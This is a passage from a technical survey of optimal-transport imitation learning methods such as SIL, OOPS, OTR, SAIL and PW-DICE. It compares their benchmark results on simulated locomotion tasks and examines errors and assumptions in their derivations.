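Exact plans have this problem too. Suppose the expert's states are 0, 2 and 5. In an episode with states 0, 2 and 3, the best plan matches the learner's 3 with the expert's 5, at a distance of 2. In an episode with states 0, 3 and 5, it matches the 3 with the expert's 2, at a distance of 1. Computing the plan after the full episode removes PWIL's dependence on the order of the states, but a state's reward still depends on which other states the learner visits.

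SIL addresses this with a network f that turns each state-action pair into a vector. The ground cost between two pairs is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. In every iteration, SIL matches each learner trajectory with a randomly chosen expert trajectory and computes the Sinkhorn plan. It then adjusts f by one step to increase the distance between learner and expert, and updates the policy to reduce it. Unlike Wasserstein methods in the dual form, which use a network to estimate the distance, SIL computes the distance directly from the cost that f defines. But the policy and the network still have opposing objectives, as in GAIL.

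The ablation replaced the learned vectors with the raw state-action pairs, so that the cosine cost stayed fixed throughout training. With eight expert trajectories, the average task rewards were:

| Task | Expert | SIL, learned cost | SIL, fixed cosine | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,355 | 3,335 | 521 | 3,217 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,727 | 4,819 | −845 | 4,902 |
| Walker2d | 3,496 | 3,420 | −2 | 3,394 |
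| Ant | 5,063 | 5,113 | 608 | 5,112 |
| Humanoid | 6,303 | 4,456 | 448 | 1,249 |

With a fixed cost instead of a learned one, SIL failed on every task. On Ant, its score fell as demonstrations were added, from 1,482 with two trajectories to 608 with eight and 114 with 32. This suggests that the problem was the training signal, not a shortage of demonstrations. Papagiannis and Li conclude that adversarial training of the cost is crucial.

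The table also compares SIL with GAIL, which uses a discriminator. With eight trajectories, SIL did about as well as GAIL on four of the five tasks. On Humanoid, it was well ahead with eight or 16 trajectories but behind with 32, averaging 5,593 to GAIL's 6,253. With two trajectories, it was also far ahead on HalfCheetah, at 4,665 to 765, and on Ant, at 4,982 to 3,444. SIL's clear advantages over GAIL therefore all came with smaller sets of demonstrations, in experiments where the learner was given the expert's actions and had the same body as the expert.

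### OOPS: a fixed distance and stored experience

OOPS keeps the Sinkhorn plan but replaces the learned cost network with a fixed ground cost, the square root of the Euclidean distance between two state transitions. The square root makes large distances count for relatively less. Because OOPS matches state transitions, it needs no expert actions. After each episode, it computes the plan, assigns a reward to every step, stores the episode, and trains the policy on all stored episodes.

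Chang and colleagues compared OOPS with four other methods, all learning from states alone. PWIL and SIL use optimal transport, and the researchers removed actions from both by running PWIL on single states and SIL on state transitions. f-IRL learns a reward from the difference between the expert's and learner's state distributions. OPOLO combines a discriminator with a model that predicts the missing actions. Each method had one demonstration, one million interactions and five random seeds. The researchers paired OOPS with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, TD3 and the older DDPG, so it appears twice. A score of 1 equals the expert's average.

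| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOPS with TD3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| OOPS with DDPG | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| PWIL, states | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| SIL, transitions | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.41 | 0.07 |
| f-IRL | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| OPOLO | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

OOPS with TD3 came close to the expert on four tasks and led by a wide margin on Humanoid. Its lead over the discriminator-based OPOLO was smaller on other tasks. On Ant, OPOLO scored 1.02 with four demonstrations, level with OOPS. On Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot, OPOLO scored 0.76 with one demonstration and 0.98 with ten, while OOPS scored 1.01 and 1.03. OOPS's advantage on these tasks is therefore mostly that it needs fewer demonstrations.

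SIL's very low scores in the table show that it learns slowly, but not how well it would have done on transitions with its usual budget. Papagiannis and Li trained it for 250 iterations of about 50,000 interactions each, or 12.5 million in total, and for 17.5 million on Humanoid. A budget of one million interactions allows about 20 such iterations.

*FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) later found limits to OOPS as well. It tested OOPS in another simulator, DFlex, with eight state-only demonstrations and 10 to 15 million interactions. OOPS scored 0.93 on Hopper and 0.88 on Ant, but 0.01 on Humanoid and 0.00 on a humanoid driven by 152 simulated muscles. A state-only version of DAC, which uses a discriminator, did worse on the first two tasks and better on the last two, scoring 0.32, 0.09, 0.57 and 0.06. OOPS was also slow to compute because it matches entire episodes, and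 after three hours of training on Ant it had reached only 0.23.

### Old rewards and the assumption of steady improvement

Much of OOPS's sample efficiency comes from reusing old episodes, but the rewards in those episodes measure how far an earlier policy was from the expert. Chang and colleagues justify the reuse by assuming that the current policy is at least as good, by the transport objective, as every earlier one. Under that assumption, the total cost of an old episode is an upper bound on the current policy's distance from the expert.

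That assumption is very close to what training is supposed to achieve. Reinforcement learning with neural networks does not guarantee it, and performance often dips during training. If an earlier policy was at distance 1 and the current one is at distance 2, the old total understates the distance and the bound fails.

Even when the bound holds, it does not show that training on old rewards brings the current policy closer to the expert, because the old total does not change with that policy. The bound also covers whole episodes, while the learning algorithm works with single steps. A state's penalty depends on the other states in its episode, so a state stored with a penalty of 2 might get a penalty of 1 in an episode produced by the current policy. The good scores on most tasks support reusing old rewards much more than the inequality does.

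The derivation also contains a sign error. Chang and colleagues define J as the expected sum of rewards, which is minus the transport cost, and then write:

max over π, min over θ, of J = min over π of the expected W

The left side can never be positive and the right side can never be negative. The inner minimum is wrong as well. In the example in metres, J is −1.5 for the cheapest plan and −3.5 for the crossed plan, so minimising J selects the most expensive plan. The correct statement is:

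max over π, max over θ, of J = −(min over π of the expected W)

The correction matters for classifying the method. The printed equation gives the policy and the plan opposing objectives, while the corrected one gives them the same objective, as the primal form requires. The smoothing term has a similar error. Chang and colleagues subtract an entropy that they define without its usual minus sign, which, read literally, would reward sharp plans instead of smooth ones. Their 2024 version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* repeats both equations, but the experiments don't depend on either because the algorithm computes the usual Sinkhorn plan.

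### Why the two ablations disagree

A fixed cosine cost ruined SIL, so the natural suspicion is that OOPS succeeds because it uses a better distance. Chang and colleagues' ablations mostly rule this out. They changed one part of OOPS at a time, with TD3 and ten demonstrations, and recorded the percentage change in score:

| Change to OOPS | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
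| Fixed cosine cost | 0 | −10 | −4 | −3 | −35 |
| Cost learned as in SIL | −21 | −77 | −102 | −18 | −98 |
| Single states, not transitions | 0 | −34 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Greedy plan, as in PWIL | −15 | −8 | −45 | −1 | −19 |
| Exact solver (network simplex) | −11 | −6 | −1 | −2 | −34 |

With a fixed cosine cost, OOPS lost at most 10% on four tasks and about a third on Humanoid. The same kind of cost left SIL with almost nothing. So a fixed cosine cost is not hopeless in itself, and the explanation must involve the other differences between the methods:

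| | SIL | OOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Matched objects | State-action pairs | State transitions |
| Learning algorithm | TRPO, which uses each batch of episodes once | TD3 or DDPG, which reuse stored episodes |
| Interactions | 12.5 to 17.5 million | 1 million |
| Reward scaling | Shifted, doubled, then normalised by a running standard deviation | Minus the transport cost |

Neither group varied these differences one at a time with both kinds of cost, so their results do not show which one is responsible. Experiments by Cândido Ramos and colleagues make reward scaling and the learning algorithm likely causes. Their method, FOCUS, uses a fixed cost to compare short windows of the learner's motion with segments of the demonstrations, and improves the policy with gradients that pass through the simulator's physics. With the mean squared distance as ground cost and the negative cost as reward, it scored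 0.82 on Hopper and 0.01 on each of Ant, Humanoid and the muscle-driven humanoid. Changing the reward to exp(−cost) raised the scores to 0.99 on Hopper, 0.82 on both Ant and Humanoid, and 0.91 on the muscle-driven humanoid.

The best scaling also depended on the distance. With a cosine cost, the exponential gave 0.36 on Humanoid, while a logarithmic transformation gave 0.93. A researcher who tried only the exponential might have concluded that the cosine cost did not work.

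Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Cândido Ramos and colleagues kept the FOCUS rewards but trained the policy with two standard algorithms, SAC, which reuses old data, and PPO, which does not. On Hopper, the squared distance scored 0.34 with SAC and 0.92 with PPO, while the cosine cost scored 0.84 with SAC and 0.59 with PPO. Scores varied widely between runs, so these rankings are uncertain. On Humanoid, neither algorithm exceeded 0.25 with either cost, whereas FOCUS itself reached 0.82 and 0.93 with the two costs.

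The failure of the learned cost inside OOPS also probably has little to do with the merits of learning. A stored episode's reward stays the same under a fixed cost, but it changes whenever a learned cost is updated, so stored rewards go out of date unless the method recomputes them all. SIL avoids this problem by discarding its data after each iteration. An adversarial cost may therefore suit a method that learns only from fresh episodes but not one that stores them.

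In their comparison of solvers, Chang and colleagues found that at very low ε the Sinkhorn plans had a lower transport cost than those from network simplex, an exact method. No valid plan can have a lower cost than the exact optimum, so either the simplex solver stopped early or the Sinkhorn plans did not quite meet the row and column totals. The lower scores in the last row of the ablation table are therefore weak evidence that smoothing itself helps.

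Papagiannis and Li's claim does not hold in general. OOPS reaches expert level on four locomotion tasks with a fixed cost, and FOCUS does well on bodies that are much harder to control, though it uses a differentiable simulator. However, Papagiannis and Li's ablation shows that a fixed cost can fail badly when the rest of the method does not suit it.

### Labelling recorded data

Much of this difficulty comes from computing rewards while the policy is changing. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) avoids this with Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR), which computes the rewards once, before training, and so needs no assumption about steady improvement. OTR starts with a large set of recorded trajectories without rewards and one or more expert demonstrations. It computes a Sinkhorn plan between each recorded trajectory and a demonstration, and sets each step's reward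 to the negative of the cost of moving its mass. An exponential then squashes the rewards into a limited range. Any offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, meaning one that learns from recorded data without acting, can train on the labelled trajectories.

The transport plan itself may contribute little in this setting. In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) compared OTR with a rule that sets each state's reward to minus its distance from the nearest expert state. This rule uses the same matching as the PWIL variant with unlimited capacity. They trained two offline algorithms on nine simulated locomotion datasets and summed the normalised scores.

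| Rewards | Total with IQL | Total with ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|
| True task reward | 709 | 796 |
| Transport plan (OTR) | 662 | 752 |
| Nearest expert state | 679 | 758 |

The simple nearest-state rule did slightly better with both algorithms. But when the learner had to collect its own data on nine robot-arm tasks, that rule never succeeded, whereas transport rewards led to an average success rate of 44%. Training on the sparse true reward gave 21%.

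Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the rule rewarding states that resemble some part of the demonstration but belong to the wrong stage of the task, such as its start. A transport plan limits this because it must use every expert state, and rules that also enforce the order of the states did better still. Recorded data already contains trajectories that make progress, so the offline learner depends less on the reward to discover them.

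### No change of dynamics

None of these studies gave the expert and the learner different dynamics. Papagiannis and Li, Chang and colleagues, and Cândido Ramos and colleagues all trained their experts on the same simulated bodies as their learners. In Dong and colleagues' locomotion tests, the demonstration was the best trajectory from the dataset being labelled. Chang and colleagues mention robots whose commands do not match the demonstrator's as a reason to learn from states alone, but their benchmarks do not test this.

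The dispute over learned costs could well be resolved differently there. In the corridor, under the plain Euclidean distance, the learner's transition from cell 0 to cell 1 is 1 away from the expert's transition from 0 to 2, while staying in cell 0 is 2 away, so the fixed cost favours moving forward.

SIL uses a network to learn a cost on state-action pairs. If a network learned the cost on transitions instead, it could map every transition that only the learner makes to one direction and every transition in the demonstration to the opposite direction. Moving forward one cell and standing still in cell 0 would both have the maximum cost of 2, and only resting in cell 4, which the expert also does, would have zero cost. The reward would no longer distinguish progress from standing still, and neither would a perfect discriminator's reward. SIL updates its network by only one step per iteration,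 so it might never reach this extreme, but its training objective pushes the network toward it whenever the dynamics leave a difference that the learner cannot remove.

A fixed cost avoids this, but someone must still choose what to match. Chang and colleagues match transitions, which a learner with different dynamics may not be able to reproduce. Their ablation suggests that single states are often enough, since using them made almost no difference on four tasks, although it lowered performance by 34% on Walker2d. The scaling of the reward also needs more care when a perfect match is impossible. For example, the logarithmic transformation in FOCUS mainly magnifies differences between very close matches, which a slower or heavier learner may never achieve.

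## The case for pairing a Wasserstein term with next-state prediction

PWIL, SIL and OOPS train the learner on a transport reward alone, and in their main tests the learner had the same dynamics as the expert. Liu and colleagues designed State Alignment-based Imitation Learning (SAIL) for a learner whose dynamics differ. They argue that such a learner needs to match the expert's overall distribution of states, but that this is not enough because it doesn't specify which state the learner should move to next. SAIL therefore combines a global term, which rewards the learner for bringing its states close to the expert's in Wasserstein distance, with a local term, which pulls each action toward one that would lead to the expert's likely next state.

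### A critic over single states

The global term uses the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, with a critic f that sees single states. A gradient penalty, an extra loss for slopes that depart from one, keeps f near the slope limit. In an episode of T steps, the reward for moving to state sₜ₊₁ is

rₜ = (1/T) [f(sₜ₊₁) − average of f over expert states]

These rewards sum to the learner's average critic value minus the expert's. The critic maximises the negative of this sum, so the sum equals −W only when f is the best critic for the current policy. Liu and colleagues present maximising the reward as equivalent to minimising W, which overlooks that the sum can differ from −W when the policy changes and the critic stays fixed.

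If the critic stays fixed while the policy changes, its rewards can be misleading, as the earlier example in metres shows. The expert's states are 1 and 5, the learner's are 0 and 3, and f(x) = x is an optimal critic with a gap of 1.5. With this critic, a learner that then spends the whole episode at 3 metres gets a total reward of 0, as if it had matched the expert, although its true distance has risen to 2. A learner that stays at 10 metres gets +7, even though its true distance is 7.

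SAIL has to refit its critic as the policy changes, so its training is adversarial, like GAIL's. SAIL's published algorithm also computes each batch's rewards before refitting the critic to that batch, so the rewards would add up to only approximately −W, the negative Wasserstein distance, even without the errors of a neural critic.

### One hundred fast laps and ten slow ones

The local term addresses Liu and colleagues' example of a learner whose 10 slow laps cover the same states as the expert's 100 fast ones. Suppose that, on a ring of ten cells, the expert advances one cell per step for 1,000 steps and completes 100 laps, while the learner advances one cell every ten steps and completes 10. Each spends 100 steps in every cell, so the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of positions is zero. A constant critic is then optimal, and its reward gives the learner no incentive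 to speed up. A learner running in the wrong direction would score equally well.

Matching transitions would expose the difference, since the expert never stays in a cell. Liu and colleagues matched single states because that is the looser constraint. Gangwani and colleagues later changed the mass, gravity or friction of several simulated bodies and found that a discriminator on single states was a stronger baseline than one on transitions, which supports that choice. Neither baseline used a Wasserstein distance, so the result favors matching single states whether or not the objective uses optimal transport.

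### From a predicted state to an action

The local term supplies the missing information about order. It works in four steps:

1. A predictor, trained on pairs of consecutive expert states, takes the learner's current state s and proposes a next state ŝ.
2. An inverse dynamics model g, trained on the learner's own transitions, estimates which action would take the learner from s to ŝ.
3. SAIL centres a bell-shaped distribution p(a | s) on that action, with a width set by σ = 0.1.
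4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty holds the policy close to this distribution.

In symbols, the policy maximises

L − λ KL(π(· | s) ‖ p(· | s))

where L is the objective of the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, computed from the critic's rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before any of this, SAIL trains the policy directly on the suggested actions, so that it starts with a rough version of the skill.

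The predictor is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input into a short random code and then decodes it. Because the code is random, neighbouring states tend to share a prediction. So a learner that has drifted slightly off the expert's path gets almost the same target as one still on it, and that target lies on the path. Copying the expert's action doesn't guide the learner back in this way, since the action may carry it along beside the path.

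Liu and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with 50 demonstrations and unchanged dynamics. Pre-training alone gave a score of 7,102 with a VAE that predicted states and 4,760 with an ordinary network in its place. Behavioural cloning scored 4,813, but at most 3,307 when it used a VAE to predict actions.

In the five-cell corridor, the predictor would give a learner in cell 0 a target of cell 2, which it can't reach in one step. The learner's inverse model has seen only moves of one cell, so it has to extrapolate, and a sensible extrapolation would be to move forward. This gives the learner useful guidance where a perfect discriminator on transitions gives none. For an ant with eight actuators, it is less clear that an unreachable target will produce a sensible action.

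When the expert and learner have different dynamics, SAIL first trains its inverse model on the learner's random movements and needs no expert actions. When the dynamics are the same, it also trains the inverse model on the expert's recorded actions, so those results are not quite results for imitation from states alone.

### Six altered bodies

For their main test, Liu and colleagues recorded experts on the standard Ant and Swimmer, a jointed body that moves through fluid, and trained learners on altered versions. The altered Ants were the heavy and light ones already mentioned and a disabled one with front legs cut to three quarters of their length. The heavy Swimmer had 2.5 times the normal density, and the light one had a twentieth of the normal density. The disabled Swimmer had one segment lengthened and another shortened.

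The comparison methods were behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which restricts the form of the discriminator in order to recover a reward that should carry over to other dynamics. These are average task rewards over 20 trials:

| Learner | SAIL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Ant | 5,608 | 551 | −1,089 | −62 |
| Light Ant | 4,335 | 4,937 | −972 | −626 |
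| Disabled Ant | 3,306 | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 |
| Heavy Swimmer | 286 | 256 | 255 | 301 |
| Light Swimmer | 343 | 278 | −4 | 68 |
| Disabled Swimmer | 288 | 249 | 228 | 283 |

Liu and colleagues write that SAIL led in all six environments, but in their reported results it led in four. Cloning did best on the light Ant and AIRL on the heavy Swimmer. SAIL's advantage is largest on the heavy and disabled Ants, where copied actions brought the body into dangerous states. It was also the only method that did reasonably well in all six environments. This consistency is arguably more useful than the size of its lead, because the learner cannot determine in advance whether copied actions will work.

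We can learn little about changed dynamics from comparing SAIL with the adversarial baselines GAIL and AIRL on the altered Ants, because both baselines also failed on the standard Ant. With 5 to 50 demonstrations, GAIL scored from 284 to 340 there and AIRL from −839 to −386, while the expert scored about 6,190. Other researchers got far better results with discriminators on the Ant. Papagiannis and Li's GAIL matched their expert in 2020. Gangwani and Peng gave a discriminator only the expert's states and reached 3,217, against an expert score of 4,800.

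These tests also did not include a discriminator that saw only states. GAIL matched state-action pairs, so SAIL's lead over it could come from dropping the actions, from the Wasserstein distance or from the predictor.

### An ant that learned a maze from a point

SAIL can also work when the two bodies have hardly anything in common. Liu and colleagues recorded a point mass travelling through a U-shaped maze and used the recordings to train an Ant to reach the other side. The Ant's state has 30 coordinates, and the researchers specified the two it shares with the point, which give its horizontal position. The predictor, trained on the point's positions, output the next position to aim for. The inverse model took the Ant's full state and this target and produced an action. After a million training steps, the Ant succeeded 80% of the time.

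This result is striking given so little shared information, although Liu and colleagues compare it with no other method. The local term seems to account for most of it, since they describe the predictor and the inverse model in their account of the task but do not mention the critic. The critic also probably helps little in a maze, because a slope limit based on straight-line distance prevents it from assigning very different values to nearby positions on opposite sides of a wall. The predictor avoids this problem by following the point's route step by step.

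### How much of the gain belongs to transport?

Liu and colleagues compared their full method with each term alone on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, using 20 demonstrations and the same pre-trained starting policy. The full method did best, followed by the KL penalty alone and then the Wasserstein term alone. With only the KL penalty, the score on Humanoid gradually declined, which they attribute to the predictor's output not being useful once the learner is far from the demonstrations. The Wasserstein critic still penalises such states, so the full method's score did not decline in this way.

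This supports pairing the terms, but the expert and learner had the same dynamics. The only ablation on an altered body uses the heavy Ant, and it changes only the predictor. The VAE's β, which is unrelated to PWIL's β, controls how strongly the VAE smooths its codes.

| Predictor | Score after pre-training | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, β = 0.2 | 259 | 282 |
| VAE, β = 0.15 | 1,150 | 1,503 |
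| VAE, β = 0.1 | 1,219 | 5,208 |
| VAE, β = 0.05 | 988 | 4,851 |
| VAE, β = 0.01 | 741 | 1,921 |
| VAE, β = 0.005 | 321 | 399 |
| Ordinary network | 359 | −62 |

Every row includes the Wasserstein term, yet the final scores range from −62 to 5,208, so the transport reward evidently could not make up for a poor predictor. The range of good β values is also narrow and would be hard to find without a task reward.

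With the best predictor, online training added about 4,000 points. The transport term may account for much of that gain or almost none of it, because the inverse model also improves during this stage. The inverse model first trains on random movement, which contains few of the transitions that walking needs, and later on the learner's own attempts to walk. *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2020) relied on the same effect with simulated robot hands. It trained the policy and the inverse model together so that each improved the other, and did considerably better than reinforcement learning without demonstrations on four tasks, with no transport term. Running SAIL on the heavy Ant with the KL penalty alone would have shown how much the transport term contributed, but Liu and colleagues report no such run.

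The later paper *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to separating the parts, though again with unchanged dynamics. It combines one inverse-dynamics penalty with each of three rewards. Its method, MAAD, applies the inverse model to the expert's recorded transitions and pulls the policy toward the resulting actions, without a next-state predictor. The reward comes from a discriminator on transitions, a Sinkhorn plan with a fixed cosine cost, or the plain distance to the expert's state at the same time step.

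Without the penalty, neither the Sinkhorn reward nor the plain distance reached expert level within the training budget on any of the 11 tasks. With the penalty, both did well on most DeepMind Control Suite tasks and usually learned faster than the discriminator version, but they failed on the suite's walking bodies. On the OpenAI Gym tasks, the Sinkhorn version was slower than the discriminator. The discriminator with the penalty was the most dependable combination, reaching expert level on every task except one with a simulated dog.

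An inverse-dynamics penalty helps a transport reward a great deal, as Liu and colleagues would expect, but it also helps a discriminator. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a similar design that combines a next-state planner and an inverse model with a discriminator instead of a Wasserstein critic.

Transport's poor results on its own may also be partly due to the learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues and Cândido Ramos and colleagues both trained with PPO, which discards its data after each update. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) introduced LWAIL, which trains a Wasserstein critic on a learned representation of states and has no next-state predictor. On four locomotion tasks, where 100 is the expert's score, LWAIL averaged 99 with TD3, which reuses old data, and 25 with PPO. On HalfCheetah, one of the two bodies in SAIL's ablation, it scored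 90 with TD3 and 1 with PPO. OOPS also reached expert level on four tasks with TD3 and transport alone. So a predictor isn't essential when expert and learner share the same dynamics. It may have helped SAIL partly by compensating for a learning algorithm that works poorly with transport rewards.

*Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations* (2023) pairs a transport reward with a discriminator's reward, on the grounds that matching whole trajectories may neglect the similarity of individual state-action pairs.

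### The two-state argument against AIRL

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that SAIL can learn behaviour that AIRL cannot. Their example has two states, 1 and 2. From either one, the learner can stay or switch, and the expert switches at every step. AIRL's reward for moving from s to s′ always has the form

φ(s) + ψ(s′)

For switching to be the only optimal policy, they reason, moving from 1 to 2 must earn more than staying in 1, which requires ψ(2) > ψ(1). Moving from 2 to 1 must also earn more than staying in 2, which requires ψ(1) > ψ(2) and contradicts the first condition.

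This step compares only immediate rewards, but the conclusion also holds when later rewards are counted, as they are in reinforcement learning. The learner receives φ(s) whichever move it makes, and all later rewards depend only on the state it moves to. So if state 2 is the better destination from state 1, it is also the better destination from state 2, and the learner should stay there.

But the same reasoning applies to SAIL's own global reward, which depends only on the next state, so the Wasserstein critic cannot make switching uniquely optimal either. SAIL solves the problem because its predictor gives state 2 as the next state from state 1, and state 1 from state 2. AIRL with the same predictor would solve it too. The example is a good argument for adding next-state prediction to a reward of this form, but not for preferring transport to AIRL.

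Liu and colleagues also claim that walking bodies such as Walker and HalfCheetah are extensions of the two-state example, which goes further than the proof. The simulator's states include speeds, and a reward for forward speed alone can make a cheetah run in a regular cycle, even though that reward has no term for the order of its poses. Swimming is also cyclic, yet in their tests AIRL matched the expert on the standard Swimmer and beat SAIL on the heavy one.

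Gangwani and Peng raise a more basic objection to AIRL in this setting. Its discriminator compares a learned score with the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action, and that probability can't be computed for expert data without the expert's actions.

### SAIL in other hands

*Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) provides the most informative later test under changed dynamics. It adapts SAIL to learn offline, from recorded data alone, and compares it with two other offline methods, ORIL and SMODICE. ORIL is an offline relative of GAIL, here with a discriminator on states. SMODICE, the paper's own method, also matches states, but it uses divergences of the kind GAIL uses instead of a transport distance, and it keeps the policy close to behaviour in the recorded data.

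Each method learned first from an expert with the same body as the learner, then from one with a different body: a cheetah with half the torso length, an Ant with shortened front legs, or a point mass in the Ant's maze. The table shows the percentage of its best score that each method lost when the expert changed.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Ant in maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMODICE | 71 | 3 | 30 |
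| SAIL, offline version | 89 | 7 | 51 |
| ORIL | 92 | 42 | 73 |

SAIL lost less performance than ORIL on every task, most clearly on the Ant. Both used the same offline learning algorithm, so this comparison is fairer than the original one with GAIL, although it still doesn't separate the effect of the predictor from that of the Wasserstein critic. SMODICE lost less than either without using optimal transport, so robustness to a mismatched expert evidently does not require a Wasserstein distance.

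The offline version of SAIL was also sensitive to its data. With a matching expert, it had beaten SMODICE in the maze, but its performance collapsed when Ma and colleagues reversed half of the recorded trajectories so that they ran from goal to start. *CEIL* (2023), which introduced another imitation method, reports that SAIL's published code learned standard tasks online but required a lot of computation. An offline version failed despite heavy tuning, and *CEIL* omits it from its comparisons. These failures count against the offline adaptation more than against SAIL itself, which relies on new experience to correct its critic and inverse model.

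The short-torso cheetah also provides limited evidence of how a Wasserstein critic performs without a predictor. In 2026, LWAIL scored 24.3 from that expert, against 23.2 for SMODICE and 0 for SAIL, but the comparison is loose because LWAIL trained online and the other two scores are the earlier offline results. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes the method as robust to mismatched dynamics, but LWAIL had scored 90.4 on the same body with a matching expert, so shortening the expert's torso reduced its score by 73%.

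## The case for costs that reflect reachability and time order

SAIL's next-state predictor guided an Ant around a wall that straight-line distance does not account for. Another approach is to use a distance that does account for the wall. Researchers who favor this approach attribute many failures of transport rewards to ground costs that leave out how the learner can move.

In a U-shaped maze, two parallel corridors of five cells each are separated by a wall and joined by one cell at the far end. The learner starts at the near end of one corridor, and the expert's recording finishes at the near end of the other. The finish is two cells away in a straight line but ten steps away through the maze. When the learner reaches the first bend, it has only six steps left, but its straight-line distance from the finish has grown from 2 to 4.5. If the transport plan matches both the start and the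 bend with the finish, the straight-line cost is more than twice as high at the bend as at the start.

The usual transport plans also ignore time order, so they can match a state from the end of the learner's episode with one from the start of the expert's recording if the two look alike.

### Solving for the plan and the policy together

*Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, ICML 2024) shows that switching between cosine and Euclidean distance has a large effect on the results of OTR, the reward-labelling method, on the same recorded data. In theory, the dual form used to train a Wasserstein critic also works with any distance, but a gradient penalty measures the critic's slope in Euclidean distance, which in practice becomes the ground cost.

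Their method, Primal Wasserstein DICE (PW-DICE), therefore uses the primal form. DICE stands for distribution correction estimation, a family of offline methods that reweight recorded data to resemble the behaviour they want. SMODICE is another member. PW-DICE takes the expert's states and a larger set of state-action data from the learner's own environment, much of which may show poor behaviour. It looks for the plan θ and the learner occupancy ρ with the lowest total cost:

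min over θ and ρ of Σ d(s, y) θ(s, y)

The solution has to satisfy three constraints:

- for each learner state s, the entries θ(s, y) sum to ρ(s);
- for each expert state y, the entries θ(s, y) sum to ρₑ(y);
- ρ obeys the conservation law under the learner's dynamics.

The conservation law, or flow constraint, keeps ρ feasible. PWIL and OOPS don't need it because they only score states the learner has visited, but they have to alternate between finding a plan and improving the policy. In PW-DICE both the objective and the constraints are linear, so with few states a standard solver finds the best plan and occupancy together. In the five-cell corridor, with distance measured in cells, the solution is to move at full speed, which gives a distance of 0.32 from the expert, the lowest any policy can reach.

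Continuous states need an approximation. Yan and colleagues add two penalties to the transport cost:

ε₁ KL(θ ‖ U) + ε₂ KL(ρ(s, a) ‖ ρ_D(s, a))

Here U matches recorded states with expert states at random, and ρ_D is the occupancy of the recorded data. The second penalty keeps the policy near behaviour in the data, since an offline learner cannot try anything else. With both penalties in place, the dual of the problem is an unconstrained minimisation over three functions:

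- u(s), the price of loading a unit of mass at learner state s;
- v(y), the price of unloading it at expert state y;
- V(s), a value function, which estimates how well the learner will do from s onwards.

Without the penalties, u(s) + v(y) never exceeds d(s, y) and equals it wherever the plan moves mass. In the corridor, u(s) = 4 − s is one solution. Using −u(s) as the reward then gives the learner an increase of one for every cell it advances, whereas the discriminator's reward in the same corridor fell to zero in cells 1 and 3.

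The last step is weighted cloning. The policy learns to copy the recorded actions, and a transition from s to s′ gets a weight proportional to

exp[(−u(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)) / ε₂]

The expression in round brackets measures how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. PW-DICE needs no new experience or adversarial network during this optimisation, but it depends on the recorded data containing useful actions.

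### Learning how far apart two states are

PW-DICE learns part of its ground cost from the recorded data. A network g maps each state to a vector of 32 numbers. It is trained on batches of 4,096 pairs of consecutive states to identify each state's true successor among the 4,096 candidates, which moves the vectors of consecutive states closer together. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall never appear as consecutive states, but a chain of consecutive states can connect them by a path around the wall.

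The full ground cost is

d(s, y) = β ‖g(s) − g(y)‖² − R(s)

where β sets the weight of the learned distance. R(s) is roughly the logarithm of how much more often the expert visits s than the recorded data do, and a discriminator supplies it. Yan and colleagues print R with a plus sign in this formula, which would make the expert's favourite states expensive. Their proof that SMODICE is a special case of PW-DICE uses the minus sign. In that special case the cost is −R(s) alone, so every plan for a given policy costs the same and the matching no longer matters.

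The first PW-DICE experiment used random problems with 20 states and four actions. PW-DICE came closer to the expert's reward than SMODICE and LobsDICE, a related method that matches transitions. However, the ground cost was 1 for any two different states and 0 for identical ones, so the Wasserstein distance measured only how much mass was in the wrong place. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for a cost based on reachability.

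The larger tests used four simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant), with one expert trajectory of 1,000 states. The recorded data combined 200 expert-quality trajectories with a million random transitions. In Yan and colleagues' learning curves over three seeds, PW-DICE matched or outperformed the competing methods on all four robots, while OTR performed poorly on most tasks.

The ablation of the ground cost weakens the case for the learned distance. Euclidean distance, cosine distance, the learned distance and the discriminator's term R each failed alone. The learned distance combined with R did best, but cosine distance combined with R also worked well. So the method needed R, but it could still work with a fixed distance in place of the learned one.

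Another test multiplied every state by a random matrix, which mixes the coordinates that fixed distances rely on. PW-DICE generally performed better than SMODICE. Since SMODICE doesn't use a distance between states, the test doesn't show how well a fixed distance would have worked.

### A latent space for the critic

The same three researchers, with Siqi Yang, kept the critic in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (ICLR 2026). Their method, LWAIL, still measures straight-line distance, but between learned representations of the states.

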